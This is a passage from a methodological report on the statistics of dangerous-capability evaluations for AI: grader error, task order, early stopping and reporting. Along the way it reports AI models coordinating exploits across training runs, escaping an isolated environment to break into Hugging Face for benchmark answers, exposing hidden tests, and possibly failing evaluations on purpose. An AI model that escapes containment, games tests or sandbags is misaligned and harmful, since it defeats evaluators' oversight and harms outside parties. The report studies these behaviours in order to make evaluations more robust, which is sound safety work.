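Runs may also influence one another directly. CSIS cites a timeline in which OpenAI models in training coordinated exploits through shared infrastructure, then rebuilt the channel within days after OpenAI patched it. Each trial therefore needs its own isolated environment.

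### Grader error

Many evaluators use a language model to score the results. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how the grader's mistakes change the success rate that it records:

recorded rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that the grader scores as successes. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it scores correctly.

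Suppose the danger threshold is 0.1%, and the grader catches every success but has a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It will record successes in about 0.6% of trials for a model at the threshold and 0.5% for a model that never shows the behaviour. With perfect scoring, 4,603 trials without a success would be enough to declare the behaviour absent, with at most a 1% chance of missing a model at the threshold. With this grader, a model that never shows the behaviour would average 23 false positives in that many trials. Telling 0.5% from 0.6% takes about 74,000 trials, even if the evaluator knows the false-positive rate exactly.

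Feng and colleagues estimate the grader's error rates from a small set of results that people have also labelled, then require stronger evidence to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. This works better for common failures than for rare ones. With 1,000 human-labelled failures, the standard error of a 0.5% false-positive rate is 0.22 percentage points, more than twice the gap in the example. If the labelled set contains no false positives, their formula sets both the false-positive rate and its uncertainty to zero.

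When successes are rare, it takes less work for a person to read every transcript that the grader marks as a success, about 23 out of 4,603 in the example. This removes the false positives but does not find successes that the grader missed. A random sample of recorded failures would probably not include any missed successes either, so the evaluator should test the grader on known successes from a reference model. If the grader detects only 80% of them, a true success rate of 5% will appear as 4%, and ruling it out will take at least 113 trials with no recorded success instead of 90.

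The people who check transcripts should not know how close the evaluation is to a boundary. The FDA's E20 draft warns that knowing the results so far can subtly change how investigators assess outcomes.

An evaluator who wants to estimate the success rate can rearrange the formula:

p = (recorded rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the grader's error rates and the test results. The simplest such interval can be very wide. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), better methods produced intervals about a third as wide that still had the stated coverage.

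### Task order and improved elicitation

The order of the tasks can decide the verdict. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the others, which puts its average at the 5% danger threshold. If the first 112 trials all use the tasks it never solves, the simpler version of Wald's test will always give a verdict of "absent". Running the easier tasks first causes false alarms. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on a tenth of the tasks, and never on the rest, has an acceptable average of 1%. But if the first 24 trials all come from that tenth, the model has a 71% chance of succeeding at least twice, which is enough for a verdict of "present".

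Running tasks in random order prevents a stopped evaluation from covering only the start of the task list, and Pilditch makes random order a condition for using optstop. Reviewers should check whether the completed trials cover the whole range of tasks.

Conditions that change over time cause similar errors. The MRC Biostatistics Unit at Cambridge, commenting on the E20 draft, pointed out that time trends can bias any adaptive trial. In an AI evaluation, the most likely trend is that the testers get better at elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of how large the effect can be, from an early cyber benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one type of software flaw. With better scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools), the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt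 and 100% with several attempts.

Suppose an evaluator runs 60 trials, improves the prompts, and runs 60 more, all without a success. Only the last 60 trials tested the improved prompts, so the evaluator should not count all 120 toward a verdict of "absent". A model that succeeds 5% of the time with the new prompts would still have about a 4.6% chance of failing all 60. The evaluator should restart the count for "absent" after every improvement, but keep any earlier successes as evidence for "present".

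Under the E20 draft, investigators should examine unexpected differences between the stages of a trial. This comparison is weak when successes are rare. If the success rate never changed and a model succeeded three times in 120 attempts, all three successes would still fall in the second half about 12% of the time. A dated log of every change to the prompts and tools is more reliable.

### Successes won by breaking the rules

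In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had cheated on one of its internal cyber evaluations. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model on the public benchmark ExploitGym. The models worked out that Hugging Face, another AI company, held the solutions. CSIS reports that they escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the solutions.

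A scoring choice can change an evaluation's headline result. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports an estimate of 11.3 hours for Sol if exploiting the test counts as failure. If it counts as success, the estimate exceeds the range in which METR considers its test reliable. Sol had sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and once extracted hidden source code with information about the expected answer.

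The plan should specify in advance how to score such runs, and the right score depends on the claim being tested. Copying the solutions to ExploitGym does not show that a model can solve its problems, but breaking into a real company to get them is strong evidence of a dangerous cyber capability. Recording the run only as "failed by cheating" would leave out that evidence.

Scoring every cheat as a failure can also cause a miss, because the model might have succeeded honestly if it had kept trying. Suppose a model never succeeds honestly in 120 trials but cheats in 20 of them. Counting the cheats as failures gives the evaluator 120 failures, enough to declare the capability absent under the simpler version of Wald's test, but excluding them leaves only 100, which is too few. As with runs cut off by a token limit, the evaluator does not know how these 20 would have ended. The best course is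 to close the loophole and rerun the evaluation.

NIST, the US standards agency, says scoring must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming, which is especially hard when a model can run code or use the internet. Evaluators should check transcripts and system logs for edits to the scoring code, access to hidden files and unexpected network traffic. They should check failed runs too, since an unsuccessful attempt to cheat may reveal a loophole that the model could use in a later run.

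### Models that underperform on purpose

A model might recognise a test and deliberately fail it, and running more trials does not solve this problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a dangerous model will recognise the evaluation and fail every trial. The chance of seeing no successes from that model is then at least 20%, however many trials the evaluator runs. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot fall below 0.2, so seeing no successes can divide the odds of danger by at most five. Kaur argues more generally that if one decision by the model determines all the results, no amount of testing can reveal more than that decision does.

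The results alone may look normal. One warning sign would be a sharp rise in the success rate after a little fine-tuning on similar tasks. Barnett and Thiergart think fine-tuning may work where people can supply training examples, such as known software vulnerabilities, but not for abilities that go beyond human knowledge.

They conclude that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on what a model can do. The upper limits calculated in earlier sections are consistent with this because they apply to the success rate under the conditions tested. Extending those limits to real use requires the further assumption that the model was not holding back, which the evaluator should state and support with separate evidence.

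### Estimates after an early stop

An evaluation stops early when the results are extreme, so the estimated success rate tends to be too extreme. The earlier 240-trial plan, with Pocock-type spending and a look after every 40 trials, can stop by trial 120 only if the model has had no successes or at least five. The observed success rate will then be either 0% or at least 4.2%, even if the true rate is 2%. At that true rate, about 18% of evaluations stop this early, split almost equally between the two verdicts.

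Asikanius, Wolbers and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features*, distinguish this conditional bias, which affects trials that stopped at a particular stage, from the bias averaged over all possible outcomes. The average bias is usually small because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. They cite Freidlin and Korn's finding that stopping a well-designed medical trial after collecting at least half the data has a negligible effect on the estimate. This is not very reassuring when successes are rare, because trial 120 in the example is already at the halfway point.

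One correction is the median-unbiased estimate, which is equally likely to be too high or too low over all possible outcomes. The evaluator ranks every possible outcome from the strongest evidence of a low success rate to the strongest evidence of a high one. An early stop ranks as stronger evidence than a later stop with the same verdict. The estimate is the success rate at which a result at least as extreme as the observed one would occur half the time. If the evaluation stops at trial 120 with no successes, the estimate is 0.6%, compared with an observed success rate of 0%. If it stops there with five successes, the estimate is 3.9%, compared with an observed rate of 4.2%.

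These corrections are modest and don't remove the conditional bias. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022) explains that an estimate can be right on average because it is too high after early stops and too low after late ones. Other methods target the conditional bias directly, but Asikanius and colleagues do not recommend them as the default. These methods make the estimate more variable, and can suggest that a treatment is harmful when the trial stopped because the treatment appeared to work.

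Confidence intervals need adjusting too. The same ranking gives an upper limit of 3.8% with 99% confidence after 120 trials with no successes, provided the evaluator followed the plan. If the evaluation is still running, or stops at a look for an unplanned reason, the evaluator can use repeated confidence intervals, which are wide enough that the intervals at every look are all correct with the stated probability. A simple version divides the 1% error limit equally among the six looks. If the model never succeeds, the upper limit is 14.8% after 40 trials, 7.7% after 80, 5.2% after 120 and 3.9% after 160.

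Medical researchers have no agreed method for reporting adjusted results, and Asikanius and colleagues say that most report unadjusted ones. *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs I* (2024) points to exact methods for trials with one group and a yes-or-no outcome, which is the usual form of a dangerous capability evaluation. Whichever method evaluators choose, they should also publish the raw counts so that readers can apply a different one.

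### Simulating the plan before use

A simulation can reveal mistakes in a stopping rule before they cost anything. For the running example, the evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Choose several true success rates, such as 0%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10%.
2. For each rate, generate artificial results and feed them to the software that will control the real evaluation.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times, recording the verdict, the number of trials, the cost and the final estimate each time.
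4. Check that misses at 5% and false alarms at 1% stay within their limits, and that the budget covers the longest evaluations as well as the average one.
5. Repeat the exercise with correlated tasks, grader errors and successful runs that finish before failures.

Measuring small error probabilities takes many repetitions. If the true miss probability is 1%, the standard error is 0.31 percentage points after 1,000 simulated evaluations and 0.03 after 100,000. A thousand repetitions would therefore often be too few to reveal the problem with the version of Wald's test that missed 1.6% of dangerous models when the budget ran out. The E20 draft suggests 100,000 or more repetitions for false-positive rates, and fewer for quantities such as power.

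The draft also calls for a benchmark design whose properties are well understood. The fixed 229-trial plan serves this purpose because its error probabilities are known exactly (0.97% and 8.2%). If the simulation gives clearly different figures for this plan, the code probably contains a mistake. The evaluator should publish the code and the random seed (the starting number that lets others reproduce the random results).

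A simulation covers only the faults that the evaluator thought to include. Running the rule in shadow mode on a real model can then reveal practical problems, such as scores that arrive out of order.

### What to report

The table lists what readers need in order to check a stopped evaluation, with entries for an invented one that follows the Pocock-type plan.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Trial unit | One run on a fresh copy of the network |
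| Planned looks | After 40, 80, 120, 160, 200 and 240 trials |
| Actual looks | After 40, 80 and 120 |
| Boundaries | "Absent" at 0 successes by 120, 1 by 160, 2 by 200 or 4 by 240; "present" at 5 |
| Exact counts | 0 successes in 120 trials on one task; 2 further runs replaced after server faults |
| Token budget | 50 million per run; 31 runs reached it |
| Changes during the test | None to the prompts, tools or scoring |
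| Reason for stopping | Reached the "absent" boundary at the third look |
| Bound obtained | Success rate below 3.8%, with 99% confidence |
| Claim supported | With these prompts, tools and tokens, the model takes over this network in fewer than 5% of runs |

Published reports have often left out even the number of trials or the number of harmful results. Kaur reviewed nine disclosures from AI developers, dating from 2023 to May 2025, and found only one measured outcome with exact figures for both. None of the disclosures gave the correlation between trials. Without the number of trials, a reader cannot tell whether a reported success rate of 0% comes from ten trials or a thousand.

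Kaur's finding may not describe the newest reports. AISI's 2026 results for its simulated networks, for example, include exact counts.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should report about chemical and biological benchmarks so that outsiders can judge the results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied that standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included useful details that the others lacked, and all three could be improved. Canada's ISED, in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks evaluators to state a test's purpose and the uses it is meant to inform, and to document their metrics, datasets and procedures.

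Kaur's own template is the most detailed on statistics, with entries for the exact counts, the correlation, the loss ratio and prior odds, and how often the elicitation method succeeds on a reference model. But it has none for interim looks, boundaries or the reason for stopping, so an evaluator who stops early should add them. Otherwise readers cannot tell a planned stop from a decision to stop while the results looked good.

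CSIS wants developers to disclose enough about their methods and limitations for auditors to check them, without publishing instructions that would help an attacker. The items in the table meet both conditions, since none requires revealing the prompts or the details of an attack.
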